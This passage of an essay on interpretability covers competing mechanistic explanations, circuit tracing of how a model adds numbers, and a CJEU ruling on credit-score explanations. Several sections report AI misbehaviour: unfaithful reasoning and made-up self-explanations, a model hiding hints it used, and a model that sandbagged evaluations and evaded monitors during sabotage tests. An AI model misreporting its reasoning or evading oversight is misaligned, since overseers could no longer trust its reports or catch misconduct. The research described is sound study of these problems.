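The two logical forms are a less serious problem than the fact that the "at least one" step could be in either of two units. In OR-in-P, we can say that P is on when at least one input is 1, or that P is off when neither is. The first description leads to "at least one, but not both", and the second to "not both, and not neither". They differ only in which of a unit's states we call "true". Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on their second network and found that four fitted. Two were the forms above. The other two are also relabelled versions of each other, and both repeat the "at least one" check after the network already has the answer.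 The count of four therefore exaggerates how many different algorithms the network might be using.

### Swapping values between runs

Readings that give the same output for every input can still differ on what would happen if someone changed something inside the network. Causal abstraction builds on this idea by counting a high-level algorithm as an abstraction of a network only if matching interventions on the two always give matching results. Researchers usually test this by swapping internal values between runs.

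1. Run the network on one input, such as A = 1 and B = 0.
2. Run it on another input, such as A = 0 and B = 0, and record the value of P.
3. Repeat the run on the original input, but set P to the recorded value.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, using the step that is supposed to match P, and compare the answers.

In this example P becomes 0 while Q stays at 0.5, so the output unit computes −2 and outputs 0. OR-in-P predicts this, because P now indicates that neither input is 1. OR-in-Q predicts 1, because Q still indicates that at least one input is 1 and P still indicates that they are not both 1.

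P and Q each have three possible values, so swaps can produce nine combinations. OR-in-P predicts the answer correctly for all nine. OR-in-Q is right only for the three that also occur without a swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

The test also rules out a different algorithm for XOR, "A without B, or B without A". When exactly one input is 1, neither P nor Q depends on which input it is, so nothing in the hidden layer could stand for "A without B".

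Méloux and colleagues did not apply the swap test to the 45,543 interpretations of circuits, and many of those interpretations might have failed it. All 159 matches from the what-then-where search passed with perfect accuracy. So the stricter test probably eliminates many interpretations, but in this network it left far more than one.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches that passed the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions,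 perhaps because computing more functions leaves less room for duplicate mechanisms.

These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not affect large language models. But they argue that anyone who thinks it disappears at larger scales should show why. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

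### When almost any algorithm fits

In a language model, a piece of information such as a person's name is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore map the units' activity to a new set of variables, swap one of these variables between runs, and translate the result back into unit activity. The mapping is usually linear, so each variable is a weighted sum of the units' activities. They train the mapping until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

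The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof relies on five assumptions and restricts the swaps to values that the network and the algorithm produce for actual inputs.

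- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

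Since no layer loses information, a mapping can assign each pattern of activity in a layer the value that the algorithm's variable would have for the same input. After a swap, it can produce a pattern that makes the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. With such a mapping, the test therefore succeeds however the network normally gets its answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

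The invented XOR network does not meet the second assumption, because its hidden units have the same values for A = 1, B = 0 as for A = 0, B = 1. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, and "A without B, or B without A" remains excluded. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost always meet this assumption before training, if we ignore computer rounding. They think trained models come close to meeting it.

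The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find such a mapping in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They used sentences that introduce two people, Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose one. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm passed the swap test with 100% accuracy on language models that still had random weights and could not do the task at all.

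Even with the flexible mappings, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. In a different task, one of three proposed algorithms never did better than about 50%, although the researchers suspect that a more powerful mapping would have succeeded.

Someone who wants to know a network's mechanism therefore cannot rely on interventions alone. She also has to say which mappings count, or why one successful algorithm is better than another.

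### Choosing among the survivors

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the experiment with names, linear mappings became accurate only as the model learned the task, which suggests that they were detecting something real. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but admit that they cannot justify it formally, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The restriction also assumes that models store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some do not, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that allowing only linear mappings would miss such mechanisms, while allowing every mapping would find mechanisms that are not there.

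Another remedy is to require a mapping to work on new cases, such as unfamiliar names. This test would have ruled out the mapping that succeeded on random models, but it gives no way to choose between two mappings that both generalise.

Many researchers prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit. As with rule lists and decision trees, which explanation is simplest depends on what we count. If the only gates are AND, OR and NOT, "at least one, but not both" needs four gates and "not both, and not neither" needs five. If NAND ("not both") and NOR ("neither") also count as single gates, each form needs three.

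Philosophers of science treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, along with accounting for many observations at once and making predictions that could easily have turned out false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging mechanistic explanations by such virtues. Gao and colleagues' account of how a model closes brackets does well on risky predictions, because it correctly implied that the model would fail on long lists. But virtues can conflict, and researchers still have to decide how much each one matters.

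Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanatory faithfulness, meaning that an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's. This requirement does not avoid the problem either, because we already need a mapping between "at least one input is 1" and an activity of 0.5 to compare them.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, offer a more precise version of the preference for simplicity. They treat an explanation as a message that describes what a model does. The total length of the message is

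length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour.

"The network answers 1 if at least one input is 1" is a short explanation of an XOR network, but it needs a correction for the case where both inputs are 1. "The network answers 1 if exactly one input is 1" needs no correction. Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on how inaccurate an explanation may be and then look for the simplest one within that limit, rather than just minimising the combined length of the explanation and its corrections.

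They also require explanations to be compositional, so explanations of the parts must combine into an explanation of the whole. Each part's explanation has to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what that part does. "This unit computes a mathematical function" is true of every unit, but would not be detailed enough.

Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that how simple an explanation is depends on who receives it. An engineer who knows the word "XOR", for example, needs only that word. The researchers therefore measure the structure of the model instead. They reorganise a model into simpler parts without changing its overall function, and argue that under certain conditions this leads to shorter explanations for people. In one example, a model classifies animals and their colours using parts that look entangled, but the researchers can redraw it as two separate mechanisms.

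This could help engineers, but it might not explain the original model. Two networks can compute the same function by different mechanisms, as the clock and pizza networks do. If reorganising a model only has to preserve its overall function, the simpler parts might belong to a mechanism that the original never used. To rule this out, we would have to compare the new parts with the old ones, for example by intervening on both.

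### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

The case for a simple mapping is stronger than the case for a simple algorithm. A linear mapping can do little of the computation needed to identify who received a gift, so if swaps succeed with one, the network probably does most of that computation. With a flexible mapping, the computation might happen in the mapping instead. The simplicity of the mapping is therefore evidence about the network, even if nobody can say exactly how simple it has to be.

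The simplest algorithm for a task is not always the one a network uses. "Add and take the remainder" is the simplest account of the networks that learned modular addition, but it is not how they work. Networks can also have more parts than they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes cases in which removing a component changes nothing because another pathway compensates. The smallest circuit that performs the task would leave out this backup pathway, which matters to anyone who wants to disable the behaviour.

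Simplicity would be better evidence if we had reason to think that training produced simple mechanisms. Gao and colleagues had such a reason for their sparse models, because they set most of the weights to zero. Networks that learned several logic functions had fewer explanations, which may also suggest that training produced simpler mechanisms in them. For ordinary language models, nobody has shown that the simplest surviving explanation is more likely to be true. It is easier to understand and check, which is a good practical reason to prefer it but not evidence that it is correct.

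### Explanations as answers to causal questions

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods find explanations even in networks with random weights.

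The paper recommends running each method on a randomised copy of the network for comparison. This would have caught the flexible mappings in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, since they worked equally well on random models. But the paper calls this a low bar, because several conflicting explanations could all do better on the real network than on the random one.

Its larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a surrogate, meaning any simpler model that stands in for the network. This includes descriptions of the network's mechanism as well as models fitted to its outputs. To judge a surrogate, researchers must specify which causal questions it should answer, how often each question matters, what kinds of surrogate they will accept, and how they will measure its mistakes. One possible question is what the network would output if someone forced a certain unit to a certain value.

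The fidelity of the loan applicant's income rule fits this scheme. Fidelity here measures only whether the rule predicts the network's decision on each application, and a mistake is a wrong prediction. We can't use the rule to answer questions about the units, because it does not mention them. An account of the mechanism should let us answer questions about internal changes as well as inputs. On this view, a mechanism and an ordinary surrogate are the same sort of thing, but differ in the range of questions we can use them to answer.

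This resolves some of the disagreements about XOR. The two logical forms give the same answers to every question about A, B, P or Q in the invented network, so they are one explanation in two notations. OR-in-P and OR-in-Q give the same answers about the inputs but different answers about swaps. Either is enough for a user who can change only A and B, but an engineer who wants to change P needs OR-in-P.

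The proposal also helps when explanations still conflict, by distinguishing two causes. Sometimes the evidence is too thin to choose between explanations, and it helps to narrow the kinds that researchers will accept. At other times the network actually contains several pathways that are each sufficient, and researchers need to ask more specific questions, such as what happens when they disable two pathways at once.

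People who think a network has one true mechanism may object that this answers a different question. They want to know how the network works, which they think should not depend on the questions someone asks. The paper accepts this disagreement. It attributes a kind of scientific realism to mechanistic interpretability, but takes the pragmatic position that explanations are useful models for prediction and control. A realist could still use its method by asking about every possible intervention. If two explanations agreed on all of these interventions, there would be very little left to argue about, but no one can carry out every intervention on a large model.

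### Whether there has to be one mechanism

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these levels as real. They can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and, in another, explain the firing by describing the channels that let charged particles through the neuron's membrane. Williams and colleagues make the same point about sparse autoencoders, which find more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings. They suggest that different sets of features may be useful for different purposes, whereas many researchers see the variation as a sign that they have not yet found the true features.

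The invented XOR network has levels in this sense. We can treat P and Q as separate units that stand for "at least one" and "both", or together as a single variable that counts how many inputs are 1. In the second description, the network answers 1 when the count is 1. If we always swap P and Q together, this counting algorithm passes every test. It describes the same process as OR-in-P in less detail, so the two don't compete.

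The reply does not cover every case that Méloux and colleagues found. They kept the purpose and level of detail the same and still found explanations that put the same step in different units. If two explanations at the same level predict different results for the same swap, at most one of them is right.

Different circuits may sometimes implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a copying task. After seeing the sequence A B C D and then A B C again, the model has to predict D. They varied how common the words or word fragments in the sequence were and ran an automatic circuit search three times in each condition, which produced 75 circuits from five models.

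Circuits found with one kind of item generally worked on the others, even though the circuits for rare and common items looked different, as if the models had specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most conditions shared were alone enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches under the same conditions also found different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

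A test that finds no difference might be insensitive. To check this, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. They add that the method could have missed very small effects or specialisation within a single component. The results are a good reason not to infer different mechanisms from different circuit diagrams, but they do not show what the shared mechanism is.

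It may be possible to tell whether two models share a mechanism without knowing what the mechanism is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) alter parts of each model that do not affect the task to produce many variants that should work the same way, then compare the variants' internal activity. If two models share a mechanism, a variant of one should resemble the other model about as often as it resembles its own original.

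The researchers tried this on 600 small models that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built some models to sort the list and others to count, so they knew which approach each one used. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 between models that sorted in various ways, but only 0.01 between models that sorted and models that counted. On the task with names, it was much higher within two families of language models (0.73 and 0.92) than between them (0.13). If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But the method requires knowing which parts do not affect the task, and it compares activity linearly, so it still relies on some of the assumptions it is meant to avoid.

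### Certifying smaller claims

An experiment might also settle a limited claim about a mechanism while leaving the rest of the mechanism unresolved. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to work out which claims a finite number of interventions can establish and how many interventions each claim needs.

Their answer depends on how easily an experiment can distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. They call this the information distance, *D**. If *D** is zero, no number of trials will help. This is the situation of someone who sees only the outputs of two networks that behave identically. Otherwise, the average number of trials is at least

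log(1/α) / *D**,

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. For a risk of 5%, the logarithm is about 3. If each trial provides 0.01 units of information, the experiment needs at least 300 trials, and if it provides 0.0001 units, at least 30,000.

He and colleagues applied this to claims about the size of circuits. They swapped the activity of a set of components between runs and measured how often the answer changed as predicted. The circuit's size is the number of components in the smallest set for which this rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 90%. They trained 30 small networks that all performed a task with 100% accuracy. The circuit had two components in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so its size could not be inferred from accuracy.

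To certify that a circuit has at most three components, researchers need only show that some set of three or fewer passes the threshold. Several sets might pass, and it does not matter which of them is "the" circuit. The claim can therefore be proved even when the full mechanism cannot be identified. The experiment takes much longer when the best set only just passes, because halving the gap between that set's success rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the experiment's length.

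The researchers then tested seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. They registered their claims in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected each to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits, as well as a mechanism for refusing requests, and 89% of the certified claims needed a number of interventions within the predicted range. Of two models that recalled facts with 100% accuracy, one had a circuit of exactly two attention heads and the other had a circuit of exactly three.

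If the results hold up, they show that non-identifiability does not make every claim about a mechanism arbitrary. But the certified claims are modest. An engineer who knows that two attention heads are enough to carry an answer knows where to intervene, but not how the model arrived at the answer. A certificate also applies only to the chosen threshold and the kinds of prompt tested. When He and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, the circuit in one language model grew from two heads to three during training and then shrank back to two, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

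## A language model's own account of how it added two numbers

The clock and pizza networks could output only numbers, but a language model can also output an explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. They then asked how it had got there, and the reply was that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. But the researchers had traced what happened inside the model as it produced 95 and found a different method.

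The model worked out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. One path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total of about 92. Another combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a total ending in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The reply was partly right. The model did combine the 6 and the 9, apparently using a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do. But the model ran its two paths in parallel, whereas a person who carries needs the result for the ones to work out the tens digit.

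### How the researchers traced the paths

The researchers analysed features instead of single units, as in the earlier work with sparse autoencoders. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

1. They trained a replacement for the model's hidden units. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it had up to 30 million features, many of which stand for something recognisable, such as "ends in 9".
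2. They ran the model on one prompt. They copied the original model's attention and added "error nodes" to make up any remaining difference between the two models' signals. With these corrections, the outputs match exactly.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, which is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. They removed the weaker contributions, grouped similar features by hand, and drew the result as an "attribution graph".
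4. They suppressed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

Arithmetic made the features easier to label because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see which activated each feature.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 produced 91, although two numbers ending in 6 would give a last digit of 2. They therefore advise against reading much into the exact answers. The 98 would not rule out carrying anyway, since 39 + 59 is also 98 by the textbook method. The effects inside the model are better evidence of whether it carried. Suppressing either feature disabled the last-digit path but left the features for "about 92" mostly intact. If the model had been carrying,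 disrupting the ones digit should have disrupted the tens digit too.

The replacement model is a surrogate, although it has to match the original's internal signals as well as its outputs. Ameisen and colleagues accept that it might use different mechanisms from the original. Without the corrections, their best replacement for a smaller test model predicted the same next word as that model only half the time.

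The graphs also show what information attention moved, but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graphs normally leave out features that have been switched off, even when switching them off affects the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish.

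Some carrying could therefore have happened in the part of the model that the graph does not explain. But the experiments on the original model confirm that the rough-size path affected the answer, and that path is missing from the model's reply.

### A sound method that the model did not use

Carrying gives the right total for any two whole numbers, so anyone who follows the steps in the reply can see that 95 is correct without trusting the model. This makes the reply a good epistemic justification.

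A report of what produced the answer must also be one that would have changed if the process had been different. The model's reply probably fails this test. If the model had memorised that 36 + 59 is 95, it might well have produced the same sentence about carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate the ones people wrote in its training data, while its method of adding developed because it helped the model predict the right numbers. This account of training gives no reason to expect the explanations to match the method.

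The mismatch matters to anyone who uses the reply to predict what the model will do. A person who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length, but a model that combines rough estimates with a table of one-digit sums may not be able to. The two methods also lead to different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will write 85, while in a simplified version of the model's method, an estimate of 101 instead of 92 would give 105.

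### Whether such replies are explanations at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, goes further and calls these replies "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. He argues that when someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again, predicting one word after another, without access to the weights or internal activity that produced the first output. The second output therefore cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". He thinks the same is true when someone asks for an answer and an explanation in a single prompt.

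His example of the harm this can do is a legal brief, submitted by lawyers in New York, that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said yes.

The argument fits the reply about carrying, but the claim about access is too strong. A transformer writing a later sentence can use attention to access the internal activity at earlier positions, which contains more than the words themselves. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, features for the word "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line and influenced how the model composed the second. Similarly, traces of how the model reached 95 could still be available when it writes its explanation, even if it doesn't use them.

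Sarkar also counts LIME as a true explanation, meaning one grounded in the model's mechanism. But LIME's explanations depend only on the model's outputs, not on what happens inside it. If they still count as true explanations, a model's statement about itself should also count when it depends on the process it describes.

Researchers can test for such dependence. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that a model could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activity affects the last layer's, averaged over a thousand texts and many positions in each. They combine this average with the weights that turn the last layer's activity into words to get a ranked list of the words that the current activity makes more likely, immediately or later in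 the text.

In one experiment summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" before Claude answered. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude answered rugby. They also inserted a pattern for "lightning" and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought, and it named lightning. So a model's report can reflect its internal state.

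Naming a sport is easier than explaining how one chose it, but the lens also showed some intermediate steps. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and the word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. If Claude's explanation had included thinking of a spider, that part would have described a real step.

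Most of what the model does bypasses this reportable activity, which holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's total activity. When the researchers removed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning. In another experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the reportable activity. The model then named the language as French, but still continued the passage in Spanish when asked.

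Adding two small numbers may be similarly automatic, which would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku could do it without being able to report how. This is only a guess, because the lens results come from other Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues also call the lens approximate and incomplete, since it finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discussed the work with Anthropic before publication, and they say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions. This outside scrutiny is useful, but it is not a replication of the results.

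Sarkar thinks exoplanations can be useful. He says that someone who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know what the formula does, not how the model produced it. He suggests that when people ask a model to explain itself, it should first warn them that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its output. The carrying method would be an acceptable argument that the sum is 95.

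### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Many language models now write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model predicts its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can affect the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. But the steps do not always affect the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer.

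Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

- For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model really did work out the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Suggesting a wrong answer made no difference to the result.
- For a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers could not rule one out.
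- For another problem with the same cosine, they told the model that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When they suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that one.

Tracing one example takes a lot of work, so most researchers test written reasoning without looking inside the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned them. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

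Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions, with each hint pointing to a wrong answer. Three kinds were claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it before, or that the automated grader expected it. The other three presented the answer as coming from a stolen answer key, put it in a label that looked like data about the question, or moved it to the first position.

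Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if its answer changed to the one hinted at. The disclosure rate is then

(influenced answers whose written reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced answers).

Hints influenced 10,276 answers, excluding the hint that only moved the answer. Another language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. A second method, which first searched for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6%. The two methods' results differed widely for some models.

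| Model | Disclosure rate, single judge | Disclosure rate, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is almost double the one Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks this is probably because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

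How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. By the single judge's count, they acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. This reasoning would therefore be more useful for detecting cheating than for detecting a model's tendency to stick to its previous answers.

Users who see only the final answer would learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap does not show that models treat hints differently from other omitted material.

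Some answers may also have changed for reasons other than the hints, since Young does not describe adding an irrelevant sentence as a comparison. In those cases, the reasoning would have been right not to credit the hint. An account that does mention a hint may still be unfaithful in other ways. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. Such tests can expose an unfaithful account, but passing them does not establish that an account is faithful.

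Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithfulness on ordinary test questions and found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

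A model's written reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour even if it is not a complete account of what the model did. OpenAI calls this monitorability and has tested its recent models for it. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

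These results mainly show what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall, and saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. It still concludes that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

This may become more urgent if models do more of their work without writing it down. Astra uses a "looped" design, in which signals can pass through the same layers repeatedly before the model produces a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further and producing models whose reasoning steps nobody could read.

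### Whether people do any better

People also misreport why they did things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by naming whatever cause would commonly seem plausible. Lindsey and colleagues give a very similar explanation of why the model wrote about carrying.

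The shoppers' disclosure rate was zero, lower than that of any model in Young's study. The comparison is not quite fair, because the hints were written into the questions, whereas nobody had drawn the shoppers' attention to the order of the stockings. But it does show that if we rejected a model's stated reasons just because they sometimes misdescribe what caused its answers, we would have to reject many of our own.

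John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold AI to a double standard, partly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, without having to describe their neurons, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take a similar form. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that in some situations a double standard is justified and algorithms should be more transparent than people.

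Zerilli and colleagues make a good case against demanding a complete explanation of every model's mechanism. It is less clear that we should accept a model's stated reasons as we accept a person's, because we accept people's reasons on several grounds.

Sometimes we can check a reason for ourselves. If a colleague says that 36 + 59 is 95 because 6 and 9 make 15, we can check the arithmetic, so it does not matter whether she really added the numbers that way. The same standard applies to a model.

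At other times we accept a reason because it commits the person who gives it. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lacking a qualification gives everyone grounds to complain if she then hires someone else who lacks it. Even if the reason did not cause her first decision, it may affect her later ones. The reason a model states in one conversation usually has no effect on what it does in the next.

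Training might create such a link. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the internal patterns that the training had added. So what a model is disposed to say can shape what it does, but this is no reason to assume that an ordinary model will act on the reasons it gives.

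We also know a lot about how other people think. Someone who says she carried the 1 probably learned to carry at school, and a teacher can ask her to show her work on a harder sum. The model learned its explanation from people who used a different method, so the same explanation is weaker evidence of how it added the numbers.

These differences support holding models to a higher standard than people when someone needs to know what caused an output. What a decision-maker owes the person affected is a separate question. The higher standard is also easier to apply to models. Nisbett and Wilson could not make a shopper forget her choice and choose again with the stockings in a different order, but a developer can run a model on the same question thousands of times, with and without a hint, and compare the results with the reasons the model gives.

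## A refused phone contract, and the demand for a justification

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Court documents call her CK. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand. She went to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In February 2025 the CJEU ruled, in case C-203/22, that people in her position are entitled to an explanation, and said what it must contain.

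CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke this rule, because it neither gave CK the information nor properly explained why it could not. The administrative court in Vienna, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. The Vienna court's own list of the minimum CK should receive included the data about her that went into the score, the formula, and the value the formula gave her for each factor, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* (2025) by the Swiss banking law centre CDBF.

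### What the judges asked for

According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used, and how. The court suggested telling her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm would not be sufficient, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The court rejected a detailed description of every step for the same reason in paragraph 59 of the judgment, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

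The small loan network from the beginning shows why both could fail. Its formula fits on three lines, but an applicant given those lines would have to work out for herself that her income made no difference. A list of every multiplication would be easier to check, but it would be even harder to learn from.

So the ruling mostly requires an account of input-output behaviour, meaning which data mattered and what different data would have done. The words "actually applied" also require that account to be faithful to the system. The analyst's income rule would not be, because the network ignored income. The ruling does not require a description of the mechanism like the one researchers gave for the clock network, and Dun & Bradstreet does not have to show that its method is fair or predicts well. Under the ruling, the explanation is a means for the customer to challenge the decision, but she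 must find the arguments herself.

The company also cannot refuse just by invoking trade secrets. It must show the allegedly secret information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she can see. A national law that gives trade secrets priority as a general rule is incompatible with the GDPR. Soon after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about it.

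According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court treated the credit assessment as a decision in its own right, not just as something the phone operator took into account. The duty to explain therefore fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which can say how it arrived at the rating. To know whether the refusal was reasonable, CK also needed an answer from the operator, because only the operator can say why that rating was too low for a contract costing €10 a month.

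### Two changes that would each have brought approval

What the judges suggested is a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017, partly as a way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR without opening the model. They look for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the result she wanted. If *f* is the model, *x* her actual data and *y*′ the desired output, they choose the altered data *x*′ that solve

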